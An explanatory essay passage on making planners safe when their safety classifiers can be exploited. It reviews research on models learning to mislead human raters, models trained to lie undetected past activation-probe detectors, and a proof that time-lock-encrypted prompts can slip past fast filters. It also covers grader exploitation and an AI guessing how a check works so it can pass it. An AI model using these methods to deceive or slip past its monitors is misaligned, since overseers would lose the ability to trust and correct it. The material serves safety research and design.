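Developers can sometimes infer that a plan is harmful without anyone judging it. Suppose an experienced driver always takes the long way around an aisle, and the planner finds a much faster route through it. If the driver is trying to be fast, the driver probably has a reason to avoid the aisle.

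Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, turn this idea into a training method. They prove that if an expert's behavior is the best that the constraint allows, any alternative that earns more must break the constraint. Otherwise, the expert could have earned more by choosing that alternative, and its behavior would not have been the best allowed.

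The method makes random changes to short stretches of the expert's actions and predicts the results with a learned model, so no robot has to do anything unsafe. It keeps the versions with higher predicted returns and trains a network to mark them as violations.

In four simulated mazes, the forbidden areas that the network learned overlapped the true ones by 71% on average, compared with 43% for the main older method, which also learned from examples of unsafe behavior. Overlap is the area that both maps mark as forbidden, divided by the area that either does. On five simulated robot tasks, violations were 35% to 97% lower than with the older method.

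Zhang, Chou and Chiu also used a planner to find routes through the learned maps. In the maze whose learned map was most accurate, the planner using that map spent 8% of its time in the forbidden area, compared with 14% using the older method's map. A planner that knew the true constraint never entered the area. They didn't add the bad routes to the training data and search again, so the experiment doesn't show whether doing so would correct the learned constraint.

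Inferring that a route is forbidden because it is "too good" also works only if the expert is excellent. Human drivers take detours out of habit, and a planner is useful mainly because it finds routes that people overlook. A classifier trained this way could reject those better routes. In the warehouse, these false alarms wouldn't injure anyone, but enough of them would make the planner pointless.

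### Who decides that a plan was harmful

Christiano's catastrophe model assumes that an overseer can recognize harm in any example. The five-step loop depends on this assumption more than ordinary training does, because the planner keeps producing cases unlike any the overseer has judged.

Carrying out a plan is the most direct way to judge it, but doing so can hurt someone, and one run shows only one outcome. If a plan injures a worker once in 100 runs, a developer would need 299 runs for a 95% chance of seeing an injury. A developer who ran it once and saw no injury would probably add it to the training data as safe.

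A simulator makes it easy and safe to run plans repeatedly, and the experiments on Wall used one. But a warehouse simulator must include a model of how people move. If the simulated workers always step aside, plans that depend on this will look safe. Retraining removes only the misses that the simulator reveals, so the classifier's misses among these plans will remain.

Human judges can recognize harms that nobody programmed into a simulator, such as the blocked fire exit. But they are slow, and Redwood found that they disagree about borderline cases. They may also have trouble with plans whose consequences unfold over many steps.

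AI judges are fast enough for millions of plans, but their verdicts can differ widely. Bukharin and colleagues had people and two language models judge whether their attacks on one reward model had succeeded, meaning that the reward model preferred the worse answer. The success rate was 83% according to the human judges, 71% according to DeepSeek-R1 and 24% according to Llama 405B. Part of the gap comes from a stricter rule for the AI judges, whose verdicts had to stay the same when the two answers were swapped. But AI judges can also overcount successes. For a simpler attack that replaced words with synonyms, the success rate was 56% according to DeepSeek-R1 and 20% according to the human judges.

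Disagreement between two reward models takes fewer resources to measure, but it too is a useful signal only in some cases. On the attacker's answers, larger disagreement usually meant a worse answer (correlation −0.70). On ordinary answers, disagreement was almost unrelated to quality (−0.05). A harmful plan that looks ordinary would therefore be hard to detect this way, and an answer that both models score too highly would never enter the training data.

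### The floor under a measured miss rate

Wrong labels limit how low a failure rate anyone can measure. Let h be the true share of harmful plans among those the planner finishes. Suppose the overseer overlooks a fraction a of the harmful plans and wrongly condemns a fraction b of the safe ones. The measured share is then

$$h(1-a)+(1-h)\,b$$

Even if no plan is harmful, the measured share of harmful plans will be b, the rate at which the overseer wrongly condemns safe ones. An overseer who makes this mistake once in 1,000 plans will report about 1,000 harmful plans per million, so the classifier can never pass a test that allows none. Checking each report again helps if the second judge makes different mistakes. Redwood's labelers disagreed about nearly 200 times as many snippets as the final classifier missed, so ambiguous labels were far more common than the failures the team wanted to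 measure.

Overlooked harm is more dangerous because it makes the results look better. If 1% of the finished plans are harmful and the overseer overlooks 5% of those, the developers measure a harmful share of 0.95%. Retraining might bring the measured share to zero while one plan in 2,000 is still harmful but labeled "safe". The true share could even rise, because the planner now has to look elsewhere for fast plans, and the only harmful ones it can still find are those the overseer also overlooks.

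Finding examples of rare harms also uses up the overseer's time. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) considered a case in which deceptive answers were rare, so most of the expensive labels went into finding enough of them to train a detector.

### When optimization reaches the overseer

The errors described so far were accidental, but a system rewarded during training for the overseer's approval can also learn what the overseer tends to get wrong. *Language models learn to mislead humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) gave an early demonstration, in which training on human approval made language models better at convincing people that wrong answers were right.

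Replacing the person with an AI judge doesn't solve this. Zhang, Huo and colleagues cite earlier attacks in which adding the word "Solution" or a single colon led AI judges to give an answer a high score, whatever its quality. Language models also tend to rate their own output more highly, so an AI judge might favor plans from a similar model.

The most detailed measurements come from research on lie detectors. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a detector can protect a careless overseer. The detector is a probe on a language model's activations, like the one Anthropic uses. A careful judge sees every answer the detector flags, and a cheap judge sees the rest.

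The researchers simulated both judges. The cheap one preferred an undetected lie to the truth 73% of the time, while the careful one preferred a lie only 12% of the time. The researchers trained a reward model on these preferences, then used it to train the language model. An undetected lie was therefore the most rewarding answer, much as a fast harmful plan that passes the classifier is the most rewarding plan for a robot.

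When the detector used for labeling caught 99% of lies, 34% of the smallest model's answers after training were lies that got past the detector. The figure was 14% for the largest model, which had 405 billion parameters. For this final check, the researchers had set the detector to catch 99.9% of lies in test data. The miss rate on prepared lies was therefore a very poor guide to how often the trained model would lie undetected.

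Some of the lying began before reinforcement learning, when the models learned to imitate the answers that the judges preferred. For the larger models, reinforcement learning with a good detector reduced undetected lies, and the improvement with size is encouraging. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that they could do without the careful judge by rejecting every flagged answer. In the earlier study by Cundy and Gleave, models lied more when the detector caught fewer lies, so a better detector helps.

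The detector did much worse when its training data didn't match the answers it had to judge. When it was trained on other models' answers and then tested on those of one mid-sized model, at its strictest settings it flagged more than half of the truthful ones. A planner creates the same mismatch every time retraining the classifier pushes it toward new plans.

A warehouse planner is a much milder case than a chatbot that learns to lie. CEM doesn't receive the overseer's verdicts and can't flatter the overseer, so it can exploit the overseer's mistakes only indirectly, when the classifier has learned them and the search finds them. A planner that writes reports about its own plans, or that learns from the overseer's approval, would be closer to the chatbot.

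### Filters weaker than the system they judge

A fast classifier may be unable to recognize some failures, however long developers train it. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some language models, no filter that runs much faster than the model can block all harmful prompts.

Their proof hides a harmful request inside an innocent-looking prompt. A language model normally picks each word partly at random. The attacker replaces those random choices with an encrypted message, which looks just as random, so the prompt reads like any other. The key to the message is the solution of a time-lock puzzle, for example

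$$r^{(2^t)} \bmod n$$

where n is the product of two large primes. The attacker chose the primes and can use them to compute the answer quickly. Everyone else has to square r again and again, t times in a row, and more processors don't help. The target model has time to do this, so it can read the request and obey. A much faster filter doesn't, and to it the prompt looks the same as a harmless one.

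Another of their theorems covers filters that check a model's outputs, and it holds even if the filter is more powerful than the model. It applies to outputs whose harm becomes apparent only after more computation than either the filter or the model can perform, so nobody can work out their consequences in advance.

Ball and colleagues rely on three cryptographic assumptions for different versions of the result. The main theorems need time-lock puzzles. If the attacker and the model share a secret key, the proof needs only one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. If the model publishes a key that anyone can use, the proof needs public-key encryption.

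Nobody has proved any of these three assumptions. A large quantum computer would break the puzzle based on repeated squaring, so cryptographers have built other time-lock puzzles from a lattice problem called learning with errors, which may resist quantum computers. If repeated squaring failed, the main theorems might still hold with one of those puzzles.

One version needs no assumptions, so no discovery could overturn it. If the attacker and the model share a secret key as long as the message, they can use it once to hide a single harmful prompt, and no filter, however powerful, can tell that prompt from an innocent one.

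The theorems show that such models exist, though Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the ones in their proofs are contrived. The theorems rule out a filter that works for every possible model, but they don't show that a particular classifier must fail. A warehouse planner has no hidden messages to decode, and any harm it does usually appears within seconds, so a slow simulation can check for it. The theorems matter more for a capable AI that writes long plans, because its overseer may have less computing power than the AI and no quick way to predict a plan's effects.

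## Whether a safe planner needs a robust classifier

Adversarial training has not yet produced a classifier that withstands a thorough search. Developers could instead look for designs in which the planner's search doesn't favor plans that the classifier misjudges. Alex Turner and Garrett Baker, two AI alignment researchers, argued in 2022 that developers need such designs, because an AI that chooses plans by maximizing a grader's score will fail however much work goes into the grader.

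### The argument against maximizing a grader

Their argument has four premises:

1. An AI whose goal is the highest possible score will look for plans that the grader overrates, because those plans can score higher than honest ones.
2. Nobody can build a grader that is right about every plan.
3. A powerful enough search over a large space of plans will find the grader's errors.
4. This is as true for simple goals as for complicated ones, so a clearer goal doesn't solve the problem.

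Turner and Baker illustrate the argument with a mother who wants her son to work hard and behave well at school. Suppose she could make him care either about working hard or about plans that she would judge to be hard work. In the second case, he imagines how she would rate each plan and picks the one with the highest rating.

At first, both versions of the boy study. Then the boy who cares about ratings becomes a little smarter. His mother has a crush on the gym teacher, and his mental picture of her gives higher ratings to plans that involve the gym, so he studies less and spends more time there. When he is far smarter, he discovers that drawing certain scribbles on a blackboard, with his head tilted at the right angle, gets a rating of 10 million instead of the usual 8 or 9. The boy who cares about working hard might go wrong in other ways, but he has no reason to look for the scribbles.

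In this story, the boy exploits a grader inside his own head, and the mother never rates anything. The argument therefore doesn't require an AI to tamper with equipment or deceive a person. It applies equally to a frozen classifier in a warehouse robot.

The second premise rests on the number of possible plans, which grows exponentially with their length. A robot that picks one of ten movements at each of 25 steps has 10²⁵ plans. A grader that misjudged one plan in a billion billion would still misjudge ten million. According to Turner and Baker, adding an alarm for suspicious plans doesn't help, because the alarm becomes part of the grader and has to be right about every plan too. A safety classifier that vetoes plans during the search is an alarm of this kind.

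The premise about simple goals has the least support. Turner and Baker say that a superintelligent planner would exploit any grader for tasks such as making diamonds, planting flowers and moving a single strawberry. They also include tic-tac-toe, where an exact search can grade every move perfectly. The claim is plausible there only if the AI's plans can include actions outside the game, such as distracting the opponent. The size of the plan space therefore seems to matter more than the simplicity of the goal, which is mildly encouraging for a robot that plans a few movements at a time.

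In December 2022 Turner narrowed the claim to AIs that mainly or only optimize the grader's output. The cross-entropy method (CEM) is a clear example, since it keeps or discards plans by their scores alone. The narrowed claim does not cover someone who thinks of five ways to spend a day with a brother and picks the most enjoyable.

### Planning may be too useful to give up

Paul Christiano objected that developers need a way to get the benefits of planning, and that nobody knows a safe substitute. Avoiding planners would work only if planning proved ineffective or everyone agreed not to build them. Even then, a network might learn to plan internally. Wei Dai, another commenter, added that an AI searching for the best plan would outcompete one that doesn't.

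Turner answered that planning was fine and that the mistake was making the score the goal. An AI that considers every possible plan wastes effort, because it has to protect its judgment against the bad plans its search finds. But Turner had no method that keeps the benefits of search without its risks.

Tian and colleagues' planning experiments give some support to both sides. On the Wall task, a longer search made CEM's plans worse, but a full search with the round-trip check beat the best shorter search without it. Improving the grader can therefore be worth the effort, at least up to a point.

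Christiano also thought the argument mixed up two dangers. One is that an AI takes real and perhaps dangerous actions to influence a grader that exists in the world, such as a person at a screen. The other is that a grader that only scores imagined plans misjudges one, which can happen without endangering anybody. Turner replied that the argument concerned only imagined plans. Christiano's distinction still matters in the warehouse, because a plan whose delivery time the robot underestimates may just be slow, but a plan that the safety classifier wrongly passes is harmful by definition.

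### Slightly wrong values

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, agreed that a planner could exploit a flawed grader but questioned whether the alternative was any safer. A mother might try to make her son care about hard work and accidentally make him care about difficult tasks, so that he enrolls in harder and harder courses while his grades fall. Developers might train an AI to make diamonds and mistakenly reward it once for producing pictures of diamonds. If the AI came to value the pictures, it would pursue them with all its ability.

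Turner (2022) replied in *Alignment allows "nonrobust" decision-influences and doesn't require robust grading* that values can be imperfect and still work. On this view, a person's love of candy consists of thousands of small influences on decisions, such as reaching for candy when it is in sight. If one disappeared, the person would still love candy. Similarly, if one student cares slightly more about grades and another slightly more about learning, both will probably do well in school. A grader has less room for error, because the search can select a single plan that the grader overrates.

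Shah answered that the danger was learning a wrong influence by mistake, and that losing a right one mattered much less. Shah also argued that a grader only has to be good enough that this particular AI can't exploit its errors, and doesn't have to be right about every plan. The grader could also examine the reasoning behind a plan as well as the plan itself.

Steven Byrnes thought that giving an AI its own values merely hides the conflict. If the AI's idea of a diamond differs from the programmer's, what the programmer considers a loophole will look to the AI like a clever way to make lots of diamonds. After talking with Byrnes, Turner attributed most of their disagreement to unclear writing.

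Shah and Byrnes are right that this moves much of the difficulty into training, where someone still has to reward the right behavior. Turner's proposal to reward a pretrained model whenever it collects diamonds depends on those rewards being mostly correct. The change may still be worth making, because the rewards have to be correct only in situations that come up in training, while the grader of a powerful search has to score even the strangest plans the search can reach correctly. Neither side had experiments to show how much easier it is to get the rewards right.

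### Avoiding plans that exploit one's own errors

CEM predicts the result of each plan it considers, but not the result of choosing plans this way. Charles Foster, who pointed out this gap in maximizing planners generally, thought a sensible agent would consider both. It would know that an exhaustive search would probably end on a plan that fools its own grader, so it would plan some other way.

Vivek Hebbar, whom Turner quotes, turned this into a short argument. Suppose an agent scores its options with an evaluator it knows is imperfect. One option is to search very widely and carry out whichever plan the evaluator scores highest. The agent can work out that some bad plans must get very high scores and that a wide search would tend to find them, so it gives the wide search a low score and doesn't run it.

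This would weaken the link between having a flawed grader and exploiting it. Turner agrees with the conclusion and expects any agent that can think about its own thinking to avoid fooling itself, for the same reason people do. For example, a diamond-making AI that fooled itself would end up with fewer diamonds.

Wei Dai was less confident, because people can reflect on their own thinking and still join cults and invent harmful ideologies. An AI as capable as a whole society might have to consider as many ideas as a society does, including the dangerous ones. Turner replied that people usually fall for such ideas because someone else is trying to persuade them, but conceded that dangerous ideas might be more common than Turner had assumed.

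A commenter on Turner's essay suggested that as an AI matures, it may work out what its many small values have in common, combine them into one explicit goal and maximize it. The original problem would then return, with the AI's summary of its values as the flawed grader. Another commenter doubted this because even people who think a lot about philosophy rarely give up their ordinary values for a single principle.

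All of this concerns agents far more sophisticated than a warehouse planner. CEM can't decide to search less, but the planner's developers can measure how the share of harmful plans changes with search length and set a limit.

### Where a few plans come from

Turner noted that people usually consider about three plans, which leaves little room for the optimizer's curse. Shah replied that considering only a few plans does not by itself make a planner safe, because something has to produce those plans.

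Suppose one in 100,000 of the plans a source proposes is harmful and passes the classifier. If a planner chooses the best of three plans, the risk that it chooses such a plan is at most 3 in 100,000. But if developers trained the source to write plans that pass the classifier, that training was already a search against the classifier, and it could have raised the rate of such plans to one in ten. Three draws would then include at least one 27% of the time.

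Turner's own sketch of a safer planner reintroduces search. The program starts with an empty plan and draws five possible changes to it. It accepts the first one that increases the predicted number of diamonds, then repeats until no proposed change does. Thirty rounds would cover up to 150 changes, and each round would select for predicted diamonds, much as CEM selects for predicted speed. Turner calls the sketch preliminary and says it leaves a lot out. As written, its safety would depend almost entirely on the model that proposes the changes.

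### Living with helpers that can be exploited

A developer can accept that classifiers will have exploitable errors and try to limit the damage. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay by Adam Gleave and colleagues at the research nonprofit FAR.AI, recommends this approach and calls it fault tolerance. It distinguishes a main system, which acts in the world, from helpers, which train or check it. In the warehouse, the planner is part of the main system and the safety classifier is a helper.

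Gleave and colleagues knew of no machine learning system for a non-trivial task that had withstood a well-resourced attack. They also found that robustness had a price. In 2022 the best image classifier with proven resistance to small changes was 84% accurate on ordinary pictures, a level that unprotected classifiers had reached four years earlier. They expected helpers to remain exploitable by default, and rated how likely the main system was to exploit them under several approaches to alignment:

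| Approach | Main system's ability to exploit the helper | Incentive to exploit it | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a learned reward model | Medium | High | High |
| AI-assisted oversight, such as debates between AIs | Medium | High | High |
| Imitating demonstrations | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Imitation, then amplification with copies of the model | High | Low | Medium |
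| Tools that only test the finished system | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

These ratings are the researchers' subjective judgments, but the reasons behind them are useful. Reinforcement learning directly rewards the main system for any answer that the reward model overrates. Imitation rewards it only for matching the demonstrations, so fooling a helper brings no benefit. In the amplified version, a model solves hard problems by asking copies of itself questions. It can identify its own weaknesses well, but its goal is to get correct answers, so it has reason to avoid questions that would make the copies fail.

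A planner that uses a classifier in its search would belong near the top of the table, because it has the ability and the incentive to exploit the classifier's misses.

Gleave and colleagues also gave a 20% chance that someone would solve adversarial robustness before transformative AI (AI powerful enough to change society profoundly), a 45% chance that it would happen afterward, and a 35% chance that it never would. They counted the problem as solved if nobody could practically exploit an AI system to cause a catastrophe, even if an attacker could still trick a system into a trade that was 10% too generous.

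They put the most weight on a later solution because transformative AI would bring more money for the problem and could do some of the research itself. They compared this with cryptography, where attackers broke one cipher after another for decades until defenders developed ciphers that have held up since.

The estimates date from 2023, and the evidence since then is mixed. The Go program KataGo stayed vulnerable after repeated adversarial training. Anthropic's production classifiers held up much better, and the definition of "solved" requires only protection against catastrophes. But a cheap automated search broke an earlier generation of those classifiers. AI has also advanced very quickly, which leaves less time to solve robustness first.

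The main criticism in the discussion after the essay was that chatbot training doesn't need a robust reward model. When a chatbot finds answers that the reward model scores too highly, people can label those answers and use them to update the reward model. The reward model only has to be accurate about the answers the current chatbot gives. On this view, poor robustness means people must supply more labels, and larger models tend to need fewer.

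Gleave partly agreed, since a reward model's robustness doesn't matter if the finished chatbot behaves well. But if people had to correct most of the errors one by one, the number of labels needed might grow exponentially. Gleave also worried that rewarding bad behavior even once could strengthen some part of the chatbot, and that later training would teach that part to hide instead of removing it. Gleave called robustness largely intractable and was most excited about systems that don't need it.

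The criticism is fairly convincing for chatbots, but it doesn't apply to a planner. Developers can discard a reward model when training ends, while the warehouse classifier keeps classifying plans for as long as the robot works, and nobody corrects it between rounds of search.

### Four designs that lower the pressure

Each of these designs removes a different step in the argument from a flawed classifier to a harmful plan:

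| Design | Premise it removes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| A few plans from a trusted source | A powerful search works against the grader | Results stay close to what the source can do |
| Verdicts kept out of the search | The search can select plans for passing the classifier | The robot stops whenever the check refuses its plan |
| Several separately trained checks | Safety depends on one grader being right about every plan | More false alarms and more computing |
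| Conservative defaults with a backup action | An error by the classifier leads to harm | Slower work |

The warehouse developers could train a model to imitate careful human drivers, draw ten plans from it and use the fastest one that passes the classifier. The quantilizer bound limits the chance of using a harmful plan that the classifier misses to ten times the chance with a single draw.

Drawing only ten plans may reduce performance less than expected. If the speeds of the plans follow a bell curve, the fastest of ten is on average about 1.5 standard deviations faster than a typical plan, and the fastest of 9,000 is about 3.8 faster. Ten draws therefore give about 40% of the speed gain of 9,000 draws, with a 900th of the worst-case increase in risk.

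But imitation limits the robot to roughly what its teachers can do, and Carey's quantilizers mostly failed to beat imitation. Gleave and colleagues note that drawing many plans also takes too much computing, and suggest training a model to imitate the winning plans so that it produces good ones in one attempt. The model's plans would then already reflect one round of selection, and searching over them would add another. If developers trained a model on the best of ten plans and then picked the best of ten from that model, the risk could rise by as much as a hundredfold.

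**Verdicts kept out of the search.** *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* recommends that the main system be unable to query a helper that isn't needed for its training. For the robot, this means that a final classifier checks only the finished plan, and the robot brakes if the classifier rejects it. Suppose one finished plan in 1,000 is harmful and the classifier misses 5% of the harmful plans that this planner produces. Then one plan in 20,000 is both harmful and approved, and searching longer doesn't let the planner adapt to the classifier's verdicts.

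The final check will sometimes leave the robot standing still. If the planner took no account of people and a fifth of its plans were dangerous, the robot would stop on at least one job in five. Developers can make these stops less frequent by using another classifier inside the search, as long as the safety guarantee doesn't depend on that classifier. They also have to calibrate the final check on harmful plans that this planner produces.

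Developers can reintroduce some optimization pressure against the check. If a planner fails, a company that has spent a lot on it will probably adjust it and try again. After enough attempts, the company may get a planner whose errors the check happens to miss. The same problem occurs when researchers repeatedly tune a model on one test set.

If three separately trained checks each miss 5% of harmful plans and their errors are independent, only one harmful plan in 8,000 gets past all three. If each also refuses 5% of safe plans, together they refuse about 14% of them.

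Independence is hard to achieve. If a shelf hides the worker from the only camera in 1% of harmful cases, adding more classifiers that use that camera cannot bring the combined miss rate below 1%. Attacks on one model also often work on others. Gleave and colleagues report that an adversary trained only against KataGo won about 3% of its games against two other strong Go programs, but a human player on their team who learned its strategy and adapted it over a few games then frequently beat one of those programs. The team therefore recommends checks that use different methods. The warehouse could combine a classifier with a laser scanner that measures distance directly.

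When a commenter suggested choosing plans on which many graders agree, Turner replied that one part of such a system would still be trying to trick the others. This problem arises if the planner has access to the graders' scores, but is much smaller if the graders check plans only after the search has finished.

The robot could slow down by default whenever it isn't sure that an area is empty, and brake as a backup if a plan fails its check. A classifier error would then cause a delay more often than an injury. Gleave and colleagues describe a self-driving car that circles the block when there are stickers on road signs, because its reward model is flawed. As long as the reward model still penalizes crashes heavily, the passengers lose some time but nobody gets hurt. A classifier in such a system needs to be robust only against errors that cause serious harm.

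How much caution hinders a robot depends on the task. The running robot of Ma and colleagues lost little reward by being cautious, while the more cautious filter of Seo and colleagues took control more than five times as often as the ordinary one. If a warehouse robot had to halve its speed on 40% of its route, each trip would take 40% longer.

A backup also requires an action that is safe in nearly every situation. A slow robot on a flat floor can stop, although stopping in front of a fire exit is not entirely safe. A surgical robot may have no such action in the middle of an operation, so its developers would have to rely more on the classifier.

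The designs work well together in the warehouse, because a robot that proposes few plans, checks each one afterward and can always brake can tolerate occasional misses by the final classifier, as long as the measured miss rate is low. For a much more capable AI, keeping the verdicts hidden would give less protection. Gleave and colleagues point out that an AI with long-term goals could, if it knew people would test it, guess how a check works and try to pass it without ever having queried it. CEM can't do this because it has no information about the final check and no goal beyond the current delivery.
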